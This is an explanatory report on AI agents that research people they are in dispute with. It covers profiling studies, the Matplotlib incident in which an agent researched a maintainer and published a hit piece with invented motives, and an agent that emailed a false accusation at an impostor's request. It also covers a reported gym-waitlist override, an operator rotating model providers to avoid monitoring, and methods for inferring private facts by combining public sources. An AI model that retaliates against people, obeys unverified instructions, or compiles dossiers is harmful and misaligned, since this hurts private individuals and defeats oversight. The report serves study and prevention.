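# When AI Agents Research the People They Are in Dispute With

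## What it means for an agent to investigate an opponent

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a task over many steps using tools such as web search, email or code hosting. An agent with web access can look up a named person, read what public sources say about them and write up the results in a file. People have always researched one another, for good reasons and bad, but with an agent it now takes very little effort. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that takes minimal details, typically a name and an affiliation, and produces a personal profile with over 90% factual accuracy within ten minutes, for under three dollars. In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) had agents answer intrusive questions about consenting volunteers and found that they matched professional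 investigators at one-eighteenth of the cost.

Such research raises a particular problem when its subject is the counterparty, meaning the person on the other side of a dispute with the agent or whoever the agent works for. The dispute may give the agent a good reason to look that person up, but it may also give the agent a reason to hurt them, and in either case the pages it reads may all be public.

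### Agents, principals and operators

The word "agent" has two older senses. In law and economics, an agent acts for someone else, the principal, and *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes a description of this arrangement as an "ancient device for getting business done". In computer science, an agent is anything that acts, whether or not it acts for someone else. AI agents inherit both senses. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines an agent broadly as a compound software system that includes at least one AI model and takes actions within an environment. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which documents 30 widely used products, is stricter. It required a system to do most of a task without continuous human input, pursue a high-level goal through several tool calls of its own, change things in the world as well as converse, and cope with vague instructions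 across different kinds of task. It adds that words such as "choose" and "pursue" are shorthand for computation. The same caution applies to saying that an agent "decides" to look someone up.

An AI agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, and its operator is whoever sets it up and runs it. Often one person is both, as when someone installs an agent on a laptop and tells it to chase a refund. The roles separate when a charity runs an agent for its clients, or when one agent hands part of a job to another. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) allows the "originating principal" to be a human user, a service or another agent upstream, with authority passing down a chain of delegation. An agent at the bottom of such a chain may be given a name to look up without being told about the dispute that prompted the request.

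The same paper sorts an agent's tools into those that read, such as search and retrieval, and those that write, such as sending messages or creating documents. OpenClaw, free software that people run on their own computers, offers both. Its documentation lists web search, page fetching, a browser, file editing, messaging and scheduled background work. With these general-purpose tools, an agent can find a page about a person, save a note on it and post the result without human involvement at any step. An agent can therefore cause harm directly, as Staufer and colleagues point out, whereas chatbots often cause it through a user who acts on their answers. The person affected may not know that software is involved, since most of the agents in the index do not disclose by default that they are AI.

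With memory, a fact about someone that an agent stored in March for one purpose can be available in June for another. An OpenClaw agent keeps plain-text files between sessions. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes the most important of them, SOUL.md, a persona file that sets out the agent's personality and values and that the agent reads at the start of every session. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of privacy risks from memory, began with nine commercial products that offered some form of long-term memory, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Claude, though two dropped the feature during the study.

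### The agent as party and the agent as representative

Sometimes the agent is itself a party to the dispute because somebody has turned down its contribution, bid or message. The clearest examples come from open-source software, where a contributor proposes a change to a project's code, called a pull request, and a maintainer merges or rejects it. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) collected 11,048 closed pull requests from coding agents in well-known repositories. Of these, 4,274, nearly four in ten, were rejected, and humans had commented on most of the 11,048. Rejection by an identifiable person is therefore routine for an agent and needs no ill will on either side. In February 2026, however, after a volunteer at the plotting library Matplotlib declined an agent's code, the agent searched for information about him and published an attack on his character, as he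 recounts in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

"Party" here means a side in a dispute and doesn't imply legal standing. NAAG (2026), the association of US state attorneys general, reports a federal case in Michigan in which a woman suing over employment discrimination used ChatGPT to prepare her filings. The court treated ChatGPT as a tool, not a person.

That case is an example of the more familiar situation, in which the AI system works for a principal in dispute with an employer, landlord, seller or former partner. British housing disputes give some idea of the scale. PayProp's *Agencies face rising tide of AI-generated complaints* (2026) cites figures from The Property Ombudsman, a dispute-resolution body, showing that tenant complaints rose 50% in the first half of 2026. The chief ombudsman attributes this partly to AI. In Property Investor Today's *Warning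 of spike in complex AI complaints* (2026), a former president of a letting agents' trade body objects that many of these complaints rest on inaccurate information. Both outlets serve the property trade, so some irritation is to be expected, but an account from the tenants' side is similar. Bouzekrai (2026), in *Your Landlord Has a Solicitor. You Have ChatGPT. We Need to Talk*, describes a client who came to a university housing clinic with nine legal grounds that showed clear signs of AI use. The underlying problems were real, but some of the advice was incomplete or subtly wrong.

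These tenants seem mostly to have used AI to argue their case, and none of the three accounts describes research on a letting manager. But an agent that can draft a complaint can usually also look up the person who will receive it.

When an agent represents someone whose home, wage or child is at stake, that interest can justify researching the opponent. An agent whose code a maintainer has rejected has no comparable interest to serve. It may need the project's contribution rules, the maintainer's technical objections and perhaps the public record of how the project handled similar changes. Its operator may well want the code accepted, but it is hard to see how information about the maintainer's private life would help, except as a means of pressure.

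### Five steps and one deposit

Research on an opponent has five steps: deciding to look, collecting, joining, inferring, and using or publishing. Privacy scholarship has long made a similar division. TIME's *What Is ‘Privacy’* includes an outline of the law professor Daniel Solove's categories, which lists information collection, processing and dissemination separately and puts aggregation (joining separate facts about one person) under processing. The order of the middle steps can vary, since an agent may infer something from a single text before joining it to anything else. Each step can be proper or improper regardless of whether the others are.

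Leila Marsh has moved out of a rented flat, and the letting firm's manager, Colin Prewett, refuses to return her £1,400 deposit. A tenants' advice charity runs an AI agent that handles her correspondence. Marsh is the principal, the charity is the operator and Prewett is the counterparty.

If Marsh needs to find out whether the firm or the landlord holds her money, so that she knows whom to claim against, the agent starts with a reason to look Prewett up. A rude email from Prewett is not a reason by itself, even if the search finds only the firm's staff page.

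A good reason to investigate an opponent does not extend to everything the search finds. The firm's entry in the company register and published tribunal decisions about its deposits are relevant to Marsh's claim. Photographs of Prewett's children on a relative's public account are not, though they may appear in the same search results.

Now suppose the agent has opened only pages it had reason to open. Comparing three tribunal decisions shows that the firm has made the same deduction before, which is useful and fair. The agent has also read the staff page, where Prewett mentions that he coaches a youth football team, and a local news page about the firm's sponsorship of that team, which lists the season's fixtures. From those two pages it can work out where Prewett will be on Saturday morning, which neither page states and which is irrelevant to Marsh's claim.

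The agent can draw unsupported inferences even when the file contains no errors. From three decisions against the firm, it might conclude that the firm tends to charge for cleaning without evidence, and also that Prewett personally keeps the money. The decisions support the first conclusion but provide no evidence for or against the second.

Finally, Marsh can attach the decisions to her claim with the deposit scheme, or the agent can post them to a neighbourhood group with Prewett's name and photograph and suggest that people tell him what they think. The documents are accurate, relevant and public in both cases.

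Good conduct at the end does not undo the earlier steps either. If the agent compiled Prewett's home address and his family's names and then sent only a polite letter, the letter is fine, but the file may still exist when Marsh loses her claim and comes back angry. A safeguard that checks only what an agent sends would miss this case. Catching it requires a check at the acquisition stage, when the agent takes in information and before it says or does anything with it.

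### A dossier is not yet doxxing

The file on Prewett is a dossier, a record about one named person compiled from several sources. In everyday speech, people confuse compiling a dossier with several other wrongs, which also differ from one another.

Doxxing requires publication. Douglas's *Doxing* (2016) defines it as a third party deliberately putting someone's personal information on the internet publicly, often to humiliate, frighten or punish that person. An agent that compiles Prewett's address and keeps it to itself has not doxxed him. Posting the address would be what Douglas calls targeting doxxing, which reveals specific circumstances that are usually private or obscure. Posting intimate details to damage his credibility would be delegitimising doxxing. Douglas's remaining type, unmasking someone anonymous, cannot apply here because Prewett signs his emails.

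Defamation, broadly, is a false statement to others that damages someone's reputation. Falsely telling others that Prewett is a thief is enough, without any dossier, and a dossier of true facts is not defamation. *A Taxonomy of Privacy (Solove, 2005)*, cyberwar.nl's summary of Solove's article, describes blackmail as a threat to disclose personal information unless the target meets a demand, so the information may be true and may never be disclosed. Stalking is a pattern of unwanted attention to one person, usually repeated and frightening, and the watching itself may be what frightens them.

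A dossier may harm Prewett even if it leads to none of these wrongs. A file that no one opens causes him no fear and loses him no friends, but it puts someone who is in a quarrel with him one step away from each of the other wrongs, and he can't correct a file he doesn't know about. According to the theory of contextual integrity, moving information out of the setting it came from can also be a wrong in itself. Chen and colleagues found a similar view when they analysed public comments on a case in which AI search tools had pulled together scattered information about students, much of it already public. Many of the commenters described a sense of violation at the compiling.

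### What the dispute changes

In a dispute, one side gains when the other gives way, and private facts can make people give way. By contrast, an agent that looks up a stranger before a business meeting has little to gain from finding something shameful. This difference is the most obvious reason to treat research on an opponent separately.

The second reason, which has better evidence behind it, is that people in a quarrel read each other uncharitably, and language models have tended to reinforce this when a good adviser would counter it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025) reports that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than humans did. The study included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had voted that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but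 the models on average told them they were not 51% of the time. In another experiment, 800 people discussed a real past conflict with a model over eight rounds. Those who talked to a sycophantic version ended up about 25% surer of being in the right, and about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends, than those who talked to a non-sycophantic one. The sycophantic model also mentioned the other person less.

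The study concerned advice and used models from 2025, so it does not directly measure how a current agent would read a file on Colin Prewett. But the mechanism carries over easily. The agent has heard only one side of the story, from the person it is helping, and it interprets every ambiguous fact in light of that account. It reads a gap in Prewett's work history as a dismissal, and an old company that closed as a fraud. An agent that is itself the party to the dispute also lacks a principal who might object that this seems excessive.

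But people in disputes often need to know things about the other side. Marsh cannot bring a claim without knowing whom to bring it against. A buyer whose seller has stopped answering has good reason to check whether other buyers report the same, and a woman who has left a violent partner may need to know whether he has moved to her town. The stronger side in such disputes has often had solicitors and paid investigators to find these things out for years. An agent that refused all research on counterparties would leave that advantage in place.

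### The same search for different ends

Home addresses show how hard it is for an outsider to tell these cases apart. In *Dear Chatbots*, a commentary for the privacy organisation EPIC, Sherman (2026) describes asking four leading chatbots for someone's home address. All four refused, at least at first. Sherman then asked two of them where else one might find an address. Google's Gemini named several people-search websites, which compile and sell public records, while ChatGPT gave only general categories of source and offered more help if told the reason. Sherman finds such answers troubling because abusive people have used these websites for decades to find and attack their victims. That history is a strong argument, but ChatGPT's list also included courts, lawyers and process servers, who deliver legal papers, and someone with a lawful claim may need that list.

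The same holds for nearly every search in Marsh's case. A search for Prewett's name and "complaints" could come from a prospective tenant, a journalist writing about deposits, Marsh herself or someone with a grudge who wants him to lose his job, and all of them would get the same results. Chen and colleagues make a similar point about whole profiles, which could be used by harassers and phishers but also by recruitment firms screening candidates. Asking the user for a reason helps a little, but a dishonest user can easily invent one.

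Marsh's agent often has enough context to tell whether a search would help her claim or only serve her anger. It has read her emails, has the history of the dispute and may be about to write the letter in which the results will appear, whereas a search engine receives only a name and a few words. The agent's advantage disappears when it splits the work into small lookups and passes them to other agents, each of which sees only a name.

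## The Matplotlib case and other recorded incidents

In the best-documented case, an agent called MJ Rathbun researched Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, after he made a routine decision to reject its code. Matplotlib has about 130 million downloads a month and depends on volunteers to maintain it. By early 2026, coding agents had submitted so many poor contributions that the maintainers adopted a human-in-the-loop policy, which required a person who could show they understood the change to take responsibility for any new code. Shambaugh described the incident in a series of posts on The Shamblog, and the agent published its own account.

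### From a closed pull request to an attack

Shambaugh had found a small way to make Matplotlib faster by swapping one numerical function for another. He explains on The Shamblog that he could have made the change in less time than it took to write it up, but that he left it as a "good first issue" so that a beginner could learn from it. The agent found three places where the swap was safe, measured a fall in running time from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds, or 36%, and opened a pull request. Shambaugh closed it, commenting that the issue was for human contributors.

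The agent described what it did next in a log dated 11 February 2026, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026). Under the note "Research the target", it used GitHub's command-line tool to retrieve Shambaugh's profile and his history on the project. It counted at least seven of his performance improvements that Matplotlib had merged and picked out one with a 25% speed-up. The agent called it hypocrisy that the project had accepted this change but closed the agent's own pull request, which had a 36% speed-up. Under the heading "Counterattack", it recorded that it had written and published a "scathing" blog post and linked to it from the closed pull request.

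The post was about 1,100 words long and had Shambaugh's full name in its title. In it, the agent accused him of prejudice and attributed his decision to insecurity, claiming that he felt threatened by an agent that could do his kind of work and was protecting his "little fiefdom". According to The Shamblog, the agent had also searched the wider web for personal information about him and used it to argue that he was "better than this".

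The agent concluded in its log that "Research is weaponizable", because a contributor's history can supply evidence of hypocrisy. Its next steps included watching for Shambaugh's reply and documenting future incidents to build a case for the rights of AI contributors. It doesn't seem to have attacked anyone else. Later in the same run of activity, it published an apology but left the attack online.

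The attack persuaded some people. Shambaugh estimates on The Shamblog that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, generally where someone had linked directly to its blog. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story with fabricated quotations from Shambaugh, and later admitted that AI had generated them. Meanwhile, the maintainers had re-examined the speed-up and found it too fragile and too dependent on the machine to be worth having, so they would have rejected the code on its merits too.

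Shambaugh was also a difficult target. He recounts in a later post on The Shamblog that before the incident he had removed his details from online data brokers and thought about what he posted under his own name. The same search on a less careful person could have found much more. He also recognised the writer as software at once, so he did not have to wonder whether an obsessive stranger might turn up at his door, and he had time to publish a reply the next day.

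### The operator's account

About six days after the attack, the agent's operator came forward anonymously. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's conditional apology to Shambaugh in case the "experiment" had harmed him. The operator said the experiment was meant to test whether an autonomous agent could contribute to scientific software.

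The agent ran in OpenClaw on an isolated virtual machine, with its own accounts. In the statement that Shambaugh reproduces on The Shamblog, the operator describes telling it to find bugs, fix them, open pull requests and manage its own scheduled reminders. The operator also told it to blog often, so that the operator could read the blog instead of dealing with messages. The operator's messages were five or ten words long. When the agent reported a comment on one of its pull requests, the operator usually answered, "you respond, dont ask me". After it reported the angry reaction to the attack, the operator told it to act more professionally.

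The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before publication. Between those two denials, the operator wrote, "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". Taken literally, this is an admission, but the sentence is probably missing a "not", since it otherwise contradicts everything around it.

The operator also switched between several models from different providers, so that no one company could see everything the agent was doing. This matters because a provider can monitor requests, refuse some of them and suspend customers who misuse the service. If one provider's model looked up Shambaugh's contributions and another's drafted the post, the first provider would have seen what looked like ordinary project work and the second what looked like an opinion piece.

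*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler et al., 2026) explains that OpenClaw puts the persona file and other instruction files into the model's context on every turn. Any of the providers could therefore have read how the operator had configured the agent. But because the operator switched between them, none could follow the agent's conduct from one day to the next, and if one had closed the account, the operator could have carried on with another. The switching also makes it harder to learn from the case. Nobody outside knows which model wrote the post, so no developer can examine why its model did so. Only the operator could have seen everything, and by their own account they barely watched the agent.

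### What the persona file left open

The persona file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, call things out and champion free speech. The instruction under "Don't stand down" was not to let humans or AI bully or intimidate it. The file had one rule limiting the agent's behavior: "Don't be an asshole. Don't leak private shit. Everything else is fair game."

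The second sentence of that rule forbids leaking, and only private information can leak. Shambaugh's contributions were public, and presumably so was whatever else the agent found about him, so it could combine all of it and publish it with his name attached without breaking the rule. The operator may have been thinking mainly of their own secrets. The sentence also applies only when the agent discloses something. It doesn't limit whom the agent may research, why, or how thoroughly, and the words "fair game" give it permission to do that research.

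Most people would say that the post broke the instruction not to be an asshole. But the instruction doesn't explain how to tell what counts, and the rest of the file describes the same behaviour in more favourable terms. If closing a pull request counts as bullying, then attacking the person who closed it counts as pushing back. The agent's log follows this pattern closely, with its advice to "fight back" and not to accept discrimination quietly. The agent could publish the draft without anyone's approval, so only its own reading of the rule determined whether the post went online.

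Shambaugh finds it remarkable how ordinary the file is. It contains no jailbreak, an elaborate trick for getting a model past its safety training. Still, one case cannot establish that these lines caused the attack. Testing that would require running the same agent many times with and without them.

### Was anyone directing the agent?

On The Shamblog, Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without the operator's instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human posed as an AI.

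As evidence that the agent acted autonomously, he points out that it was active on GitHub for 59 hours straight and that the attack came eight hours in. The research and the long posts followed each other too fast for a person to have produced them by hand. The agent's prose also has the usual marks of AI writing, whereas the operator's statement has spelling mistakes and a different kind of apostrophe. The apology, the absence of further attacks and the operator's eventual appearance all make a deliberate provocation less likely.

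Even if the agent acted alone, either a human or the agent itself could have written its combative persona. Misspellings such as "Your a" and "ammendment" suggest that a human wrote some of the lines. Others read like AI prose, and OpenClaw's default file includes an invitation for the agent to edit it. The operator claims not to know when "Don't stand down" and the line about free speech were added or changed, and says that the agent had earlier spent time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Shambaugh suspects that the operator planted several lines and the agent added to them.

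In support of the possibility that the operator directed the agent, Shambaugh says that the operator is anonymous, apologised half-heartedly, waited six days and may have made up the whole account, including the persona file. The operator could also have messaged the agent at any point in the 59 hours. Somebody launched a cryptocurrency named after Rathbun within an hour or two of the story taking off, which would give a motive, though Shambaugh thinks it was probably the work of unconnected opportunists. In support of the possibility that a human was posing as the agent, he notes that nothing like this had happened before and cites an early Tsinghua University study, which estimated that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook.

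This evidence is much better at ruling out a human posing as the agent than at ruling out an operator directing it. Nobody types at regular intervals for 59 hours, but an operator could send a one-sentence instruction in a few seconds and leave no public trace. Nearly all the evidence on whether that happened is testimony. The operator denies giving the order. The agent commented that it was told to stop arguing with maintainers only after the incident, but The Shamblog rightly treats that comment as confused, since the agent also claimed to have deployed itself.

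Some commenters have questioned whether the agent acted on its own. Commenting on *Malicious AI* (2026), a post on Bruce Schneier's security blog, Daniel Feenberg objected that nobody can call the agent autonomous without seeing the prompt, and that the human should bear any blame. A reader of The Shamblog thought the attack too different in tone from the agent's other posts and suspected that a person was role-playing through the agent. Another responded to Shambaugh's argument that ChatGPT or Claude would refuse to write such a piece through their own websites. This reader pointed out that the operator need not have asked for a hit piece, because asking for an emotional reply to discrimination would have been enough.

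Some experimental evidence also supports the sceptics. Shapira and colleagues ran OpenClaw agents at about the same time and found that they very rarely used the software's scheduling features to pursue goals by themselves. The agents kept asking for instructions, including one that a researcher had told to act autonomously. However, the scheduling features were faulty for part of the study, and Rathbun's operator had explicitly told it to set up reminders and respond without asking, so it would have needed less initiative. Shambaugh's 75% is a reasonable personal estimate, but the operator's message history could raise or lower it substantially.

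Shambaugh thinks it matters less than people suppose whether someone directed the agent or it acted on its own, because targeted harassment is now easy and hard to trace either way. That is true for the person attacked, but the distinction matters more to anyone trying to prevent a repeat. If the agent was ordered to do it, it should have refused. If it acted on its own, it should not have treated a closed pull request as a reason to research the maintainer.

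### What was true, invented or impossible to check

Neither side disputes that Shambaugh closed the pull request without a technical review, and did so because the contributor was an AI. The merged improvements that the agent counted are in GitHub's public history, and checking how the project had treated similar changes was a defensible use of that history.

The agent invented the motives it attributed to Shambaugh, since a list of merged pull requests could not show that he felt insecure or feared for his own value. The charge of hypocrisy also depended on omitting the stated reason for the decision. Comparing 25% with 36% makes sense only if the decision was based on speed, but the closing comment, which the agent quoted in its own log, gave a different reason. Shambaugh adds that the post presented hallucinated details as fact.

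The operator's identity and the model that wrote the post are unknown. The agent published a copy of its persona file that matches the operator's copy except for several missing lines at the end. This is some corroboration, but whoever controlled the agent could have arranged it. The log lists only lookups on GitHub, so there is no public record of how far the agent searched elsewhere or what it kept.

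### An accusation on an impostor's orders

It is easier to test whether an agent would attack someone's reputation when told to, and Shapira and colleagues did so. They gave six OpenClaw agents memory, email, Discord accounts and wide control of their own machines, and twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them misbehave. Shortly afterwards, in Case Study 11, Shapira posed as the owner of an agent called Ash. She told it that a man named Haman Harasha was trying to harm its owner and all Jews, then instructed it to warn all its email contacts and ask other agents to write about him on Moltbook.

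Ash emailed the warning to its full mailing list and to others. It also tried to post on Moltbook, and failed only because of an unrelated suspension. Within minutes, recipients were asking Shapira about the warning. "Haman the wicked" is the villain of the biblical Book of Esther, so the experiment damaged no living person's reputation. Ash sent the warning even though the name was a broad hint that the emergency was not real.

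Ash, which did no research and had no quarrel with the man, passed on an accusation without checking the claim or the identity of the person making it. If Rathbun's operator did order the attack, it would have taken roughly this little prompting. But Case Study 11 is a single trial of one agent running on Kimi K2.5, an early-2026 model. Several researchers failed to impersonate an owner before one of them succeeded, and in another trial an agent firmly refused to forge an email sender's address.

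The researchers got the idea for the test from an episode in the same study that had a better outcome. An agent called Doug had refused a researcher's request to move a file, while a second agent, Mira, had agreed to it. After their owner reminded them to check their email, the two exchanged summaries of their recent activity, and Doug warned Mira that the researcher was trying the same approach on both of them. The warning was correct and made both agents more careful. Without being asked, the agents had also formed a view of a named person from that person's past conduct and circulated it.

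### Incidents since February 2026

In March 2026 a dispute much like Shambaugh's arose on Wikipedia. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* describes an agent, built with Anthropic's Claude and running in OpenClaw, that created several articles before volunteers recognised its writing as AI-generated. One editor posted a string of characters that triggers Claude's safety features and stops it responding, and another blocked the account. When the blocking editor later asked what the agent was for, it replied at length and volunteered the full name of its alleged operator. An editor tried the string again, this time without effect. The agent then drafted a complaint about that editor's conduct, citing Wikipedia's rules on civility and harassment, and asked uninvolved editors to consider filing it.

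After Wikipedia's editors blocked the agent from its own talk page, it continued posting on a blog. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes its complaint that editors had questioned whether it was "real enough" to have chosen its topics. The operator called the ban an overreaction, according to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the I'm Being Censored Playbook*.

This agent, like Rathbun, responded to a refusal by publicly criticising the people responsible. But its complaint was about what an editor had said and done in the dispute, and none of these accounts describes it researching the editor beyond that. It even accepted on its blog that the block was fair. The editor it had accused did look outside the dispute, and found in the public history of the agent's code that the operator had changed the code between the two uses of the string. This explained why the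 editors' safeguard had stopped working, which they needed to know.

Bonk (2026), in *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*, relays a report that an agent removed someone from a waiting list in August 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system* adds that the agent was trying to move its user up the list and said "sorry about that" afterwards. If the report is right, the agent harmed a stranger who was in its user's way without needing to know anything about them. Like the Matplotlib case, the incident is an example of an agent overriding someone else's interests, but it involved no dispute or dossier, so it is not evidence about agents researching their opponents.

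That leaves very few recorded incidents. On 14 November 2026, the researcher J. Nathan Matias asked on the social network Mastodon whether anyone was collecting examples of AI agents used for harassment and intimidation. As an example, Matias linked to Shambaugh's case, which was then nine months old.

### What a count of incidents can show

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), the largest attempt to count misbehaviour by AI systems in ordinary use, covers a wider subject than this report. It looked for scheming, which it defines as the covert pursuit of goals that differ from those of a system's developers or users, and for related behaviour that might lead to it. The study collected 3,391,950 posts on X from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. Each post mentioned AI alongside words suggesting scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared chat.

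A cheap language model discarded about 95% of the posts, leaving 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6, a more capable model, then scored the strength of the evidence in each remaining post from 0 to 9. Of these, 895 scored at least 5, and merging reports of the same event left 698 incidents. To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Claude's agreement with the experts' consensus was 0.77, and the experts' agreement with each other was 0.70.

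Most of the incidents, 516 of the 698, scored the minimum of 5. Only the Matplotlib case scored 8, and none scored 9. The Matplotlib score is open to question. Rathbun hid nothing, since it linked to its attack from the pull request and published a log of how it had prepared the attack. The paper accordingly lists the case as "strategic misalignment", a category that does not require concealment. The score also relies on the operator's statement that the attack went against their intentions. If the operator ordered the attack, it was misuse by a user, which the paper's scale rates at 1.

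The 698 incidents are weak evidence of how often agents investigate their opponents. Most of the paper's other examples involve agents that deleted data, ignored orders to stop or faked results, and in none of them did an agent retaliate against a person for refusing it something. Monthly incidents rose almost fivefold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while the number of posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models, wider use of agents, a greater tendency to misbehave or a change in what people report could each explain the rise. OpenClaw came out and spread during the same months.

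Calculating a rate from these incidents would also require knowing how many times an agent could have behaved this way and did not. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that they have no such figure. Comparing the single known attack with the thousands of rejections that *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* counted would not give a reliable rate, because Rathbun was not drawn from that sample and a retaliation that stayed private would not appear in the count.

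Case reports can still show that something is possible. Until February 2026, Shambaugh knew of no comparable attack outside laboratory tests, such as Anthropic's blackmail experiments. His case shows that software anyone can download, with a plain-English persona file and almost no supervision, can produce a researched public attack on a private individual. This holds even under the 20% explanation, because the agent still did the research and the writing.

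These sources are weakest at revealing private dossiers. People who post on X about a misbehaving agent are mostly its users, and a user whose agent has compiled a file on a landlord or a former partner may see nothing wrong with it. The person in the file usually cannot find out. Rathbun's research came to light because the agent published the results, and its log exists because the operator had told it to blog about its work. An agent with the same persona and no blog could have collected the same material and left no public sign. Model providers' logs might reveal such cases, but an operator who rotates providers, as Rathbun's did, leaves each with only part of the record.

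## How scattered public facts become a profile

Public sources rarely describe a person's life in one place. To build a profile, an agent has to collect separate facts, decide which of them concern the same person and draw conclusions from the combination. In two 2026 studies, researchers let agents search for information about consenting people, going far beyond the GitHub lookups in Rathbun's log, and measured how much the agents found and how often they were wrong.

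### From a name to a file

IcebergExplorer, the agent that Chen and colleagues built, starts from a seed, which is a few details that identify the person, such as a name and an employer. It then runs up to five cycles of searching and reading. It searches for the seed, skims the results, opens the pages that look relevant and new, and extracts facts about the person to use in the next searches. If a page mentions a computer science degree, the agent may look for the person on GitHub, and a personal homepage may link to a social media account. After each cycle, the agent lists the gaps in the profile and looks for patterns across its sources.

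Many people share a name, so the agent also has to check whether each page is about the right person. It compares the page with what the file already contains, such as the person's employer or town. IcebergExplorer gives each page a confidence score and keeps the page if the score is above 0.6. The score is the model's own estimate, so 0.6 doesn't necessarily mean a 60% chance that the page is about the right person. When later evidence contradicts a fact, the agent can update or delete it.

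Matching often works because a few details are enough to single someone out. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) cites Latanya Sweeney's finding that the combination of zip code, birth date and gender was unique for 87% of the US population. For example, suppose that in a city of 400,000 adults, one in 500 manages rented property and one in 200 coaches a youth team. If the two are unrelated, about four people do both, and one more detail, such as the school they went to, will usually leave a single candidate.

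In Chen and colleagues' formula, the agent's goal is to maximise the overlap between the facts it finds and all the true facts about the person in public sources. The formula has no term for relevance, which is reasonable for their purpose of auditing how exposed people are. But an agent told only to "find out about Colin Prewett" has much the same goal, although Marsh's claim needs only a handful of facts.

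### Facts that no source states

Chen and colleagues sort the results of such a search into three tiers by how much work they take to obtain. The first is directly identifiable information, which a source states outright, such as an email address or a link to a profile. The second is contextually inferred information, which a single source implies but doesn't state. In their example, a blogger complains about waiting to make a hook turn, an unusual manoeuvre that Melbourne is known for, and remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school. A language model can infer the blogger's city and approximate age from those remarks. The third tier is aggregated information, which the agent can obtain only by combining sources.

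As a harmless example, suppose the letting firm's staff page says that Prewett grew up in a small town in north Wales. An alumni list shows that a Colin Prewett left the town's only secondary school in 1992, and the school's history page says that the school taught nearly all its lessons in Welsh until 2001. None of these pages mentions what languages he speaks, but together they make it likely that he speaks Welsh.

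The conclusion is less certain than any of the facts behind it. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that the former pupil is the same Colin Prewett, 95% sure that the history page is right about those years and 90% sure that someone who went through such a school still speaks the language. If these doubts are independent, the chance that all three are true is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 77%, but the file will probably record that he speaks Welsh without mentioning the uncertainty.

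It does no harm if Marsh writes to Prewett in Welsh and he can't read the letter, but agents reach much more intimate conclusions in the same way. One volunteer in Chen and colleagues' study had posted about cafes near work, weekends in another city and meals at expensive restaurants. From the places, dates and prices, the agent worked out the volunteer's weekly commute, the location of the family home and a rough income bracket. Paleka and colleagues describe a dossier in which the agent compared the dates of two relationships and found that they overlapped. The volunteer confirmed this, saying it "reveals infidelity I thought was well hidden". In another dossier, the agent worked out a home address from abbreviations in a family's email domain.

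Chen and colleagues surveyed 60 people about six situations, including dating, online gaming and a client looking into someone's background, to find out whether people mind the third tier more than the others. The respondents rated the invasion of privacy as more severe at each successive tier. They also rated kinds of information on a scale from 1 to 7, with health and finances scoring 7.0, location 6.9, personal relationships 6.5 and professional accomplishments 3.1. But they disagreed about whether a stranger who profiles someone from public data invades that person's privacy at all, with answers ranging from "not an invasion" to "very severe invasion". Many people seem to object to the finished profile without being sure that reading the pages was wrong. The respondents came from university mailing lists and academic networks, and about seven in ten were men, so the general public may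 answer differently.

### Practical obscurity

Until recently, most people had little reason to worry about this kind of profile, because public facts about them were scattered and hard to collect. Lawyers call this protection practical obscurity. Anyone may read a tribunal decision, a school newsletter or the results of a local race, but to learn much about a person from them, someone has to think of looking, find all three and notice that they concern the same person. Courts in the United States and the European Union have given some weight to this protection.

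Practical obscurity protects people as long as investigating them takes more effort than the results are worth to anyone. For most people, it always has. A dispute makes the results more valuable. Marsh would make no effort to research a letting manager she has never met, but she might research the one who is keeping her £1,400. People in disputes therefore had less protection than others even before AI agents.

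Agents reduce the cost of compiling a profile. Volunteers in Paleka and colleagues' study estimated that a human would have needed a median of 30 hours to compile their dossiers. At the rate the study's professional investigators charged, that work would cost about $2,200, according to 凤凰网's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. That is probably more than Marsh's whole deposit, whereas the agent produced a dossier for about $100.

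The 30 hours, most of a working week, also protected people by giving an angry person time to calm down, get bored or decide that the quarrel wasn't worth it. An agent can finish while its principal is still angry. Using one also takes very little skill. Willison (2026), in *Profiling Hacker News users based on their comments*, describes profiling a person with a three-word prompt, "Profile this user", and a copy of their last 1,000 comments on the technology forum Hacker News.

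Some obscurity remains, because an agent can't find what nobody has put online and $100 is still enough to deter idle curiosity. Planting false information to restore obscurity looks less promising. According to 凤凰网, Paleka and colleagues tried this with one volunteer, changing details such as a birth year and a home town on social media and thanking an invented girlfriend in a paper's acknowledgements. The agent reported in its dossier that the person was practising deliberate mild obfuscation. Only the invented girlfriend had any effect, which was that the agent spent about 5% more of its budget. Better decoys might still work, since this was a single trial.

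### Agents against professional investigators

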